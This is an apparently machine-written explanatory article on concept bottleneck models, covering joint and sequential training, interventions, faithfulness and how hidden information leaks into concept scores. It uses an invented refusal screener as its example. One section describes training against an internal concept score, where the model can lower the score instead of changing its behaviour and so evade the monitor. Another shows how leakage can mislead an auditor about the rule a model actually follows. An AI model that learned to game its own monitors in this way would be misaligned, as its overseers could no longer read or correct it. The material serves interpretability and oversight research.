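# Can the Concept Layer of a Concept Bottleneck Model Stay Faithful Under Safety Training?

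## What is a concept bottleneck model, and when is its concept layer faithful?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first scores the input on a list of concepts that people chose and named beforehand, then computes its answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form. One of the paper's models graded knee x-rays for arthritis using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another identified bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The idea is older than the paper. Systems for recognising faces and animals used named attributes in 2009, but networks that go straight from pixels to answer later overtook them in accuracy.

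The design is appealing because the model computes its answer from the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of readable language models, calls a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. The usual alternative is to look for concepts in a network that has already been trained, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations. A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. Probes can also be less accurate than a CBM. In the bird task, Koh and colleagues got about 9% of concept labels wrong with probes on an ordinary network and about 3% wrong with a CBM.

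### From input to output

Consider a screener that decides whether a chatbot should refuse a request. It scores each request on three concepts: *names a weapon*, *asks for instructions* and *is fiction*. The part of the network that turns the request x into scores is the concept encoder, g, and the layer that holds the scores c = g(x) is the concept layer. A second part, the head f, turns the scores into the output, y = f(c). Suppose the head is linear, meaning that it multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

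refusal score = 2 × weapon + 2 × instructions − 2 × fiction − 3

The screener refuses whenever the total is above zero. A plain question about making a pistol at home might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The total is then 1.8 + 1.8 − 0.2 − 3 = 0.4, so the screener refuses.

Training such a network takes examples with two sorts of label, one for the right output and one for each concept. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has a part for each:

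total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The task loss measures how far f(g(x)) is from the right output, and the concept losses measure how far each concept score is from its label. The weight λ sets how much the concept losses count relative to the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the network becomes an ordinary one with a narrow middle layer.

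Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. *Joint* training minimises the whole sum at once, so the gradient of the task loss (how the loss responds to small changes in the weights) passes back through the head into the encoder. *Sequential* training fits the encoder to the concept labels, freezes it, and then fits the head to the encoder's scores. *Independent* training fits the encoder to the concept labels and separately trains the head with the true concept labels as input, so the head receives the encoder's scores only when the model is in use.

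| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

The x-ray columns give root-mean-square error on a grade from 0 to 3, and the bird columns give the share of wrong answers. The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays but reduced accuracy on birds, where joint training recovered most of the loss.

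The figures above only partly support a common summary, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) repeats, that joint training gives the best task performance, independent training gives the best concept accuracy, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. Sequential training did as well as joint training on x-rays, and the joint bird model had the lowest concept error. One likely reason for the bird result is that Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. Information about the species therefore helps to predict the concept labels, so a low concept error doesn't show that the encoder predicts wing concepts from the wing itself.

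Scores can also be soft or hard. A soft score is a probability or a real number, such as 0.9, and a hard score rounds that number to present or absent. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to use soft scores. It tests models on a toy dataset in which one class consists of exactly those points whose concept nobody can determine. A model with hard scores reached 52% accuracy, about chance. A variant that averaged many rounded predictions, and so kept a measure of uncertainty, reached 95%. However, soft scores also make leakage possible, because a real number can hold more than one yes-or-no fact. Leakage is information in the scores beyond what the named concepts carry.

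### Changing a score by hand

Because the output depends on the scores, a user can overwrite a score and see how the output changes, which is called an intervention. In the pistol example, raising *is fiction* from 0.1 to 1 lowers the total from 0.4 to −1.4, so the screener lets the request through. This edit can correct a mistake if the request really was part of a novel. It can also explain the original decision by showing that the screener refused because it scored the request as non-fiction. Either way, the edit changes the score inside the model, not the concept in the world. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with swelling, which might help a model predict arthritis even if causing a patient's knee to swell would not give them arthritis.

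In their x-ray models, replacing two scores with the radiologists' values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models gained the most, which makes sense because their heads were trained on true labels, and the intervention supplies true labels. Interventions were less reliable on joint models. With λ at 0.01, the joint x-ray model drifted so far from the labels that giving it the true concepts slightly raised its error. The joint bird model, the most accurate bottleneck on that task, did not improve under intervention either. Its head took logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, so the experimenters had to pick a high or low value from the training range to stand for "present" or "absent". When they connected the head to probabilities instead, interventions worked, but the error without any intervention rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

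So correcting a concept score can make a model worse, which is an early sign that the score no longer matches the concept it is named after. An improvement after an edit is weaker evidence that the two do match. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image classifier whose bottleneck is a written caption. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. This proves that the text classifier responds to the added words. But the added concept is also a strong hint about the right answer, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original captions meant what they appear to mean.

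### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is usually called faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) separates this into two requirements for a CBM. The report comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models through a concept layer. It treats a concept as a variable in the network paired with a card that gives the human reader a label, a short description and some characteristic words. *Causal faithfulness* concerns the variable's effect on the output. *Semantic faithfulness* concerns whether the card fits the variable, and whether the variables with cards account for enough of the model's output.

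Causal faithfulness has three conditions. The first, nativeness, requires the variable to be part of the computation that produces the output. The screener's scores meet this condition, unlike a probe's reading.

Agreement is stricter. We must be able to predict from the explanation alone how far an edit will move the output, to within a fixed tolerance. A linear head always passes because its weights give the exact change. For example, if *is fiction* has a weight of −2, raising its score by 0.9 lowers the total by 1.8. A head with several layers, like the one Koh and colleagues used for x-rays, has no single weight per concept, so the prediction takes more work.

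Validity requires edits to stay within what training prepared the network for. Setting *is fiction* to 40 would produce a total, but that total would reflect extrapolation rather than how the screener treats fiction. This condition also helps explain why models trained under different regimes respond differently to intervention. An independently trained head learned from exact 0s and 1s, but those values may be far from the inputs a jointly trained head received in training.

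The two semantic conditions are interpretation and coverage. Interpretation holds if each card accurately describes what its variable encodes. Coverage holds if the explained variables together account for at least a chosen share of the prediction and the unexplained remainder is reported.

All five conditions depend on a stated set of edits, a tolerance and a threshold, so a model can be faithful for one use and not for another. None of the conditions requires the encoder's internal workings to be understandable.

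### When the sum is right and the name is wrong

In the screener, the first kind of faithfulness can hold while the second fails. Suppose many harmless training requests came from people who mentioned a firearms licence. The encoder has no concept for that, and its *is fiction* score now also rises for licence holders. A licence holder then asks the pistol question without any story. The scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and the total is 1.8 + 1.8 − 1.4 − 3 = −0.8, so the chatbot answers.

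The score passes every causal check. It is on the path, it contributes exactly −1.4, and putting it back to 0.1 returns the total to 0.4, as the weight predicts. But the card is wrong, because the variable encodes "fiction or licence" and a reader of the explanation would conclude that the chatbot answered because the request was fiction. Madsen and colleagues make the same point with a variable that encodes "sports" together with hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution is correct, but its description is incomplete.

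Exactness is also easy to achieve when a model has a remainder term. In their own architecture, the network's internal state h splits into a part from named concepts, k, a part from unnamed ones, u, and a remainder defined as h − k − u. The three parts add up to h by definition, even if k is random noise. Since the final layer is linear, the contributions to each output also add up exactly, whether the named concepts account for nearly all of the prediction or nearly none. An edit to a concept works only if the remainder keeps its old value, because recomputing the remainder would cancel the edit. If the screener has a remainder of −1.5 on the original pistol question, the three concepts still contribute 0.4 toward refusal, but the total is −1.1 and the chatbot answers, so coverage has failed even though the contributions add up exactly.

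Good task accuracy doesn't show that a concept layer is faithful either. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that random "concepts" can reach competitive accuracy in CBMs built on top of a frozen network. They also show how this can happen when the network's activations lie in a flat space of m dimensions and the original classifier is linear. If the concept scores are at least m random combinations of the activations, with arbitrary names, a suitable head can recover the original activations and apply the original classifier to them. Every prediction then stays the same, although no score means anything. The argument requires enough scores and a head that is free to learn this inversion, so it probably doesn't apply to a three-concept screener, but it may apply to a layer with thousands of concepts.

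Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, to describe a concept encoder whose scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's own data. This is close to the interpretation condition but leaves out how the head uses the scores. Moreau and colleagues require accurate detection and also require that the scores encode nothing beyond the intended meaning. The licence example fails the second requirement, and would fail it even if licence holders were so rare that average concept accuracy barely changed.

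Tests of reliance, in turn, do not check whether the concept names are accurate. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) built a toxicity detector and named its concept variables only after training, using sample phrases and a language model's help. They deleted the variables that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with deleting the same number at random. A large difference shows that the head relies on those variables. Shuffling the names would not change that difference, so Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as summaries of evidence and test them separately.

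An auditor who tests a model from outside can only send it requests and read the replies, and no list of requests is complete. The concept layer seems to show the auditor the model's actual rule, such as refusing weapon instructions unless the request is fiction. The auditor could then object that the exemption for fiction is too wide. But in the licence example, the auditor would be approving a rule that the screener does not follow, even though the arithmetic is correct at every step, and nobody would have had reason to test the requests where the screener departs from the rule.

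### Three ways for safety training to reach the layer

Whether training causes such a mismatch depends partly on where the safety objective is applied. In the simplest case, safety is the label to predict, as in the screener, where the output is "refuse" or "answer". *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type for hate speech. Social scientists supplied a list of adjectives, a pretrained language model scored how well each one fits a post, and a small classifier computed the label from the scores. The system averaged a macro-F1 of 0.69 (an accuracy measure that counts every class equally) over five datasets and beat the latest published results on four of them. The hate-speech label trained only the classifier, so it could not change the adjective scores. At the other extreme, the toxicity detector of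 Ranjbar and colleagues learns its concept variables from the task, without any concept labels. A jointly trained screener falls in between, because the safety label and the concept labels both train its concept scores.

Safety fine-tuning a language model through a concept layer placed before its output is a different case. The trainer shows the model good responses, including refusals, and computes the loss on the words. The gradient that makes a refusal more probable passes back through the head and the concept scores into the encoder. The loss has no term for what the scores mean unless the trainer keeps the concept losses on. Madsen and colleagues kept them on when they fine-tuned their model Steerling-8B to follow instructions. Their gradients took the same path but served a different objective, so any conclusion about safety fine-tuning is an inference from their run.

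The objective can also be a reward or penalty on the scores themselves. A trainer might penalise the chatbot whenever *names a weapon* is high for its own draft reply. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the general form of this training as the task loss plus a weighted penalty computed from an internal concept score. Its experiments read concepts from ordinary networks rather than from a concept layer, but the same problem applies. The penalty can fall because the drafts stop naming weapons, or because the same draft now gets a lower score. When gradients flow through the score, training encourages both changes at once, and the model is "optimized against the very instrument used to observe it". In the first two cases, a distorted score is a side effect of learning something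 else, but here the objective is to lower the score, and a concept label marking the draft as naming a weapon works directly against that objective.

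## How does training push extra information into the concept scores?

In joint training, the concept label pushes every concept score towards the truth about the concept, while the output label pushes it towards whatever value makes the output more accurate, which can be in the opposite direction.

### Two gradients on one score

Let the screener convert its total into a probability of refusal, p, using the S-shaped logistic function, so that a total of zero gives p = 0.5. Let y be 1 for a request that it should refuse and 0 for one that it should answer. For any one concept, let s be the score, c the label (1 or 0) and w the head's weight. Both losses are cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The slope of the joint loss with respect to the score is then

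slope = λ × (s − c) / (s × (1 − s)) + w × (p − y)

Training lowers the loss by moving the score down when the slope is positive and up when it is negative. The first term always pushes the score towards its label. The second term doesn't contain the concept label, and it pushes the score in whichever direction brings p closer to y.

Suppose the screener receives two kinds of fiction requests about weapons. It should answer those from novelists and refuse those that wrap a request for working instructions in a one-line story. The label for *is fiction* is 1 for both. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, the total is −1.38 and p is 0.20. For a one-line story, the task term on the fiction score is −2 × (0.20 − 1) = 1.6, which pushes the score down. The concept term is about −1 × λ, which pushes it up. With λ = 1, the task term is larger, so the score falls even though it was right. For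 a novelist's request, the task term is −0.4, so both terms push the score up. If the encoder can tell the two kinds of request apart, training will give them different fiction scores.

Koh and colleagues mention this freedom as an advantage and describe their joint model as "allowed to modify the concepts to improve task performance".

### Sufficient but not minimal

The joint loss also has no term that would remove the extra information later. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this point with two terms from information theory. A score is *sufficient* for its concept if it contains everything about that concept, so that we can recover the concept from the score. It is *minimal* if it contains nothing else about the input. In symbols, minimality means I(S; X | C) = 0: once we know the concept C, the score S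 tells us nothing more about the input X. (I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.)

The concept loss pushes each score to carry enough information to predict its concept (sufficiency), but nothing in the joint loss pushes it to carry only that information (minimality). In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Such a leak is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model perform worse.

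Almudévar and colleagues tested the argument on images of simple objects, where the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that barely predict shape. An ordinary CBM was 99.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 24.9% when they added a strong penalty on information beyond the concepts. Most of the CBM's accuracy therefore came from information beyond its named concepts. On a second set of images, the CBM's scores reduced uncertainty about a scene's orientation by about a fifth, even though orientation was irrelevant to the task and not among the concepts. The task gradient can't explain why the scores contained this information, which probably stayed because nothing removed it.

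### What a small leak costs

A leak can add very little to the concept loss. Suppose the two kinds of fiction are equally common, and the encoder gives 0.99 to novelists' requests and 0.95 to thin stories. Their concept losses are then −ln 0.99 = 0.010 and −ln 0.95 = 0.051 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The average is 0.031 nats, compared with 0.010 if every request got 0.99, so the leak adds about 0.021 nats.

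The possible gain is much larger. If no other score separates the two kinds, the head can do no better without the leak than give each request a 50% chance of refusal, which costs ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A head that could perfectly separate 0.99 from 0.95 would save nearly all of that. So the leak lowers the joint loss unless λ is above 0.693 / 0.021, or roughly 34. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. (The x-ray models used squared error, so the threshold doesn't carry over exactly.)

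A λ above 34 would prevent a gap this wide, but a narrower gap could still leak information. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98, for example, add only 0.005 nats to the concept loss, which raises the threshold to about 137.

The head limits how much a narrow gap between scores can affect the decision. With the screener's weight of −2, a difference of 0.04 in the score moves the total by only 0.08. Even with the best possible threshold, the head would then give the right decision a probability of 51%, reducing its loss by 0.02 nats, and the leak would lower the overall training loss only if λ were below about 0.96. Reaching 99% on both kinds of request requires the total to change by 9.2, which means a weight of about −230. A linear head with that weight would refuse practically everything that isn't fiction. A head with a hidden layer could respond to the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 and ignore the rest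 of the range.

A smaller weight can produce the same swing if the head receives logits, as it did in the joint bird model. The two scores are then 4.6 and 2.9, and a weight of about −5.6 is enough. A leak can also spread over many concepts. If 112 scores, the number in the bird models, each shift by 0.04 and each has a weight of size 2, the total swings by 9.0. The concept losses then add up to 2.3 nats, so the leak lowers the total training loss only if λ is below about 0.3. The bird models used a λ thirty times smaller than that.

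Rounding erases the code. Both 0.99 and 0.95 become 1, so the head receives the same input for both kinds of request and the task loss returns to 0.693. Concept accuracy can't reveal the code because it is also computed from rounded scores, and it is perfect with or without the leak. This is consistent with *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which concludes from three image benchmarks that leakage damages the use of concepts far more than their detection. A shift that crosses 0.5, such as the licence holder's 0.7 for *is fiction*, survives rounding, but it adds 1.2 nats to the concept loss on each such request and counts as a concept error.

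The code also makes interventions unreliable. Almudévar and colleagues point out that when a score contains more than its concept, the concept label no longer determines what value to write in. Suppose an auditor agrees that a thin story is fiction and sets the score to 0.99 to confirm it. The screener was going to refuse but now answers, even though the auditor's label is correct.

### One concept doing the work of ten

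Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear experimental evidence in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. On the knee x-ray task, they trained models with only one concept in the concept layer, using each of the ten clinical signs in turn. One sign gives limited information about how severe the arthritis is, so a model that relies only on that sign should predict severity poorly. For comparison, they trained a head on the radiologists' true value for the same sign.

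| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models hardly got worse when they lost nine of their ten concepts. In the most extreme case, predicting the grade from the sign's true value gave an error of 0.80, while predicting it from the joint model's score for that sign gave 0.44. The score must have contained a good deal of information about the grade that the sign itself does not. This happened with λ = 1, so extra information can enter the scores even when the concept weight isn't very small.

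The test exaggerates the pressure, because a layer with one concept leaves out most of what the task requires. It shows what a single score can hold, but not how much each score holds in an ordinary ten-concept model. Margeloiu and colleagues studied full-sized models on the bird task, comparing how much each concept mattered for each species with how much it mattered in a head using true concepts. The R² was only 0.24 for the joint model and 0.47 for the sequential model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

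They concluded that sequential and independent models do about as well as the true concepts, as expected if the encoder never receives a task gradient. This holds for the independent models, but the sequential models had lower error than the true concepts for nine of the ten signs, by up to 0.09. The advantage is small, but a score that carries only information about its concept shouldn't predict better than the concept's true value.

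### Leakage without a task gradient

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then showed that sequential training leaks too, with an experiment designed to make the concepts useless. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the training and test images. Every concept label was therefore "absent", and a model that used only those labels would be right half the time. A model trained sequentially with soft scores got 69% right.

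The encoder was never given any information about odd and even, so no gradient pushed parity into the scores. The scores still carried parity because a soft score is a probability that depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's learned boundary between "four" and "not four". Even among images that are clearly not fours, some lie further from the boundary than others, and the distance reflects what they look like. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

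Lockhart and colleagues used a toy dataset with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. Points above zero have the concept and points below it don't. The output label runs 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But a score that rises smoothly with height keeps the four clusters in order, so a head can sort them into the right classes. The head reached 86% accuracy with soft scores and 50% with hard scores. They also repeated the digit experiment with a simpler head and got 67% with soft scores and 51% after rounding.

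Training adds extra information to the concept scores in two ways. The task gradient can push it in, and a soft score also picks some up because it is a smooth function of the input. Independent training blocks only the first, because its encoder learns exactly as a sequential one does. Its head, however, learns from exact 0s and 1s, so it never gets to fit the small variations in the scores.

Mahinpei and colleagues also replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. They drew random planes through the space of images and defined each "concept" as which side of a plane an image fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7. One random concept gave 59% accuracy with soft scores and 56% with hard ones. With a hundred, soft scores reached 92% and hard scores 78%, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly.

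Only the 14-point gap counts as leakage here, since the random concepts really do carry the information behind the 78%. Rounding can't remove that information. It removes hidden codes from individual scores, but a hundred yes-or-no answers together still describe an image quite well, whatever the questions were.

### What makes the pressure stronger

Extra information in the concept scores can lower the task loss most when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. The missing information is I(Y; X | C), the information about the output that the input contains and the true concepts don't. In the example of the two kinds of fiction, it was the whole 0.693 nats. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete if any uncertainty about the output remains once all the concepts are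 known. They found that incomplete sets are associated with more harm from interventions, meaning cases where correcting a concept makes the prediction worse. Their definition is slightly broader than requiring I(Y; X | C) to be above zero, because some of the remaining uncertainty may be noise that no encoder could exploit.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured the effect of a missing concept in a toy task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the right output is "yes" if at least two of them hold. They left out the third concept and trained a model jointly on the other two. The true labels for two concepts determine the answer only when they agree, so a model given only those labels can't exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model got above 90%. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given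 the two true labels. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

Adding an unlabelled third slot for the missing concept didn't stop the two named scores from leaking, and the slot didn't reliably line up with that concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports one explanation for leakage, that the concept layer is too small for everything in the input. A larger layer has room for the extra information, but the joint loss doesn't require the model to put it there.

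The scores contained extra information even when the concept list was complete. With all three concepts labelled, each score still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, even though the concepts were independent of one another. This inter-concept leakage occurred although the three concepts already provided all the information needed for the task.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that complete concept lists are rare in practice and that a model that doesn't leak will be inaccurate. With 22 bird concepts instead of 112, an independently trained model identified 48% of birds correctly, while a model with an extra unnamed path to the output identified 73%. This is a good argument that people will want leakage, and it also shows how much task training can improve accuracy through leakage.

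Errors in the encoder create a similar gain even if the concept list is complete. Margeloiu and colleagues got an error of 0.16 using the ten true x-ray signs, but no model that had to predict the signs did better than 0.42. The head therefore benefits from anything in the scores that makes up for wrong concept predictions. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez attribute leakage to both an incomplete concept set and an encoder that isn't expressive enough. A standard encoder scores each concept separately, so it can't represent that two uncertain concepts tend to occur together.

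A head that is too simple for the task can also cause training to push extra information into the concept scores. Suppose the model should refuse when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head can't compute this rule from true labels. If each concept alone lifts the total above zero, both together lift it higher, and the model wrongly refuses. The encoder has many layers and can compute the rule, so joint training can move the rule there. The encoder then passes the answer to the head through small differences in the scores. This leakage improves the model's refusal decisions even when the list of concepts is complete. An auditor who chose a linear head because its weights are easy to read would not find the rule in them.

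The concept weight λ determines how strongly training penalizes extra information in the concept scores. In the three-concept toy task, Mahinpei and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10. With the third concept missing, the model kept an AUC above 0.98 at every value up to 0.1, while large values markedly reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. Encoding extra information in the difference between scores of 0.99 and 0.95 improves task accuracy and leaves concept accuracy unchanged, so this procedure will tend to select models that leak.

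The last cause is an overly expressive encoder. Some designs represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. On two of the five image datasets that Almudévar and colleagues tried, one of these designs, the concept embedding model, kept clearly more task-relevant information from outside the concepts than an ordinary network with no concepts. On a third, the two kept about the same amount. This doesn't really conflict with the complaint of Havasi and colleagues, which concerns the encoder's ability to represent combinations of concepts, not how much each concept's representation can hold. The encoder's output function also matters. In another toy task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the output with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% with unrestricted scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid restricted them to between 0 and 1.

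### A refuse-or-answer label

The licence holder's request names a weapon, asks for instructions and is not fiction, but it is labelled in training as one to answer. Suppose its scores on these concepts start at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so p is 0.60. The task term on *is fiction* is −2 × 0.60 = −1.2, which pushes the score up, and the concept term is 1.1 × λ, which pushes it down. The score settles where the two terms cancel, if the encoder can detect a mention of a licence and if the head and the other two scores stay fixed.

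| λ | Final score for *is fiction* | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | Refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | On the boundary |
| 0.19 | 0.70 | −0.8 | Answer |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −1.35 | Answer |

A λ of around 0.19 gives the score of 0.7 that made the screener treat a licence as fiction. This can happen even if every label is correct. In a real training run, the other scores would move too. Their weights are the same size as the weight on *is fiction*, so the task term pushes *names a weapon* and *asks for instructions* down as hard as it pushes *is fiction* up, and the licence could lower two scores that were correct.

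The table's figures are calculated for an invented screener, and the experiments used x-rays, birds, digits and toy points, so we can only infer how far a refusal label would distort a real concept layer. There is still reason to expect strong pressure, because refusal policies have many exceptions. Every exception that the concept list omits adds to I(Y; X | C), and a new concept for licences would not cover the museum curator or the journalist.

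In independent training, the encoder never learns from the refusal label. The screener would probably make the wrong decision and turn the licence holder away, but the auditor could tell from the scores why it did so and that the list needs another concept.

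## How is leakage measured, and how much of it do trained models have?

Two models can have the same concept and class accuracy and still differ greatly in leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) trained several such pairs in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. One pair sorted images of coloured solids into 12 classes using six yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the floor's hue falls in the lower half of the range. Both models used joint training and soft scores, but one had a concept weight λ of 0.1 and the other 0.01. Both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the classes. The experimenters then replaced every score with the true concept value, an exact 0 or 1. Class accuracy stayed at 100% for the model with λ = 0.1 but fell to about 33% for the model with λ = 0.01.

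The second model's scores would have rounded to exactly the values that the experimenters put in, so its head must have relied on differences that rounding removes. Task accuracy can't reveal this, because leakage either raises it or leaves it unchanged. Concept AUC, which ranks the unrounded scores, was also perfect for both models. A perfect AUC only requires every image with the concept to score higher than every image without it, and a code hidden in the scores within each group doesn't change that order.

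### Comparing each score with its concept

Parisini and colleagues measure task leakage by comparing how much a score reveals about the output with how much the true concept reveals. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true concept label, ĉᵢ is the model's score, and y is the output label. H(y) is the entropy of y, or our uncertainty about it before we know anything else. Dividing by H(y) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

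As an example, take eight requests to the screener that all name a weapon and ask for instructions, so that only *is fiction* varies.

| Request | True label for *is fiction* | Score | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plain questions | 0 | 0.05 | Refuse |
| One licence holder's question | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| Three novelists' requests | 1 | 0.99 | Answer |
| One thin story | 1 | 0.80 | Refuse |

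The right output is "answer" for half of the requests, so H(y) is 1 bit (0.693 nats). For either value of the true label, the outputs split three to one, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits. The label therefore provides 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the output. Each score occurs with only one output, so the score provides the full 1 bit. CTL is (1 − 0.19) / 1 = 0.81, even though concept accuracy is 100%. Rounding the scores would reduce CTL to 0.

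Real soft scores almost never repeat exactly, so counting them in a table like this would make every model appear to leak everything. Parisini and colleagues instead use a nearest-neighbour estimator, which in effect checks whether examples with similar scores tend to have the same output.

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

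The subtraction accounts for concepts that really do occur together. For example, requests that name a weapon may often ask for instructions, in which case the two scores should be correlated.

CTL compares amounts of information without checking whether the information is the same. Suppose the encoder scores each of the eight requests as high or low and gets half of them wrong. It scores one plain question, the licence holder and two novelists high, and the other four low. The high group then has three requests to answer and one to refuse, and the low group has one to answer and three to refuse, the same split as with the true labels. CTL is 0, even though the score has lost information about fiction and gained other information that helps predict the output.

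Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring what the scores add once we already know the true concepts:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

For the scores in the table, this gives 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 bits, the same as CTL. For the half-wrong scores, it gives 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, where CTL was 0. Because the formula uses all the scores together, it can also detect information that appears only in a combination of scores. CTL misses this information because it is computed from one score at a time.

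To estimate the two entropies, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the output from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The difference between their average losses is the leakage estimate. They tested the method mainly on artificial scores containing known amounts of extra information. In nearly all settings the estimate fell as that amount fell, most reliably with XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. A classifier's expected loss is never lower than the true entropy but can be higher, so if the second classifier predicts poorly with its additional inputs, the difference can drop below zero.

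### Putting in the true concepts

Interventions test leakage through the model's behaviour. True concept values should improve the predictions of a head that relies on what the names say, but they can harm one that relies on extra information, as with Koh and colleagues' joint x-ray model at a λ of 0.01. Parisini and colleagues turn this into an intervention score:

S_int = accuracy of a new head trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model's own head

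Both heads receive the true concepts, and the first term allows for tasks where those concepts don't determine the answer. For the leakier model of the coloured solids, the new head reached 100% accuracy and the model's own head about 33%, so S_int was 0.67. In another pair, both models had a λ of 5 and about 99% accuracy on concepts and task, but S_int was 0 for the model that used probabilities and 0.30 for the one that used logits.

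They then checked on five datasets whether their leakage scores predict S_int across many jointly trained models with different values of λ. Three of the datasets are synthetic: a small table of numbers, flat shapes and the coloured solids. The other two are the bird images and a set of skin lesions with 18 concepts. The table gives each measure's correlation with S_int. One of the measures is the older Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), computed by training a small network for every pair of concepts to see how well one concept's score predicts the other's label.

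| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number table, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Number table, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Coloured solids, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Coloured solids, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
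| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

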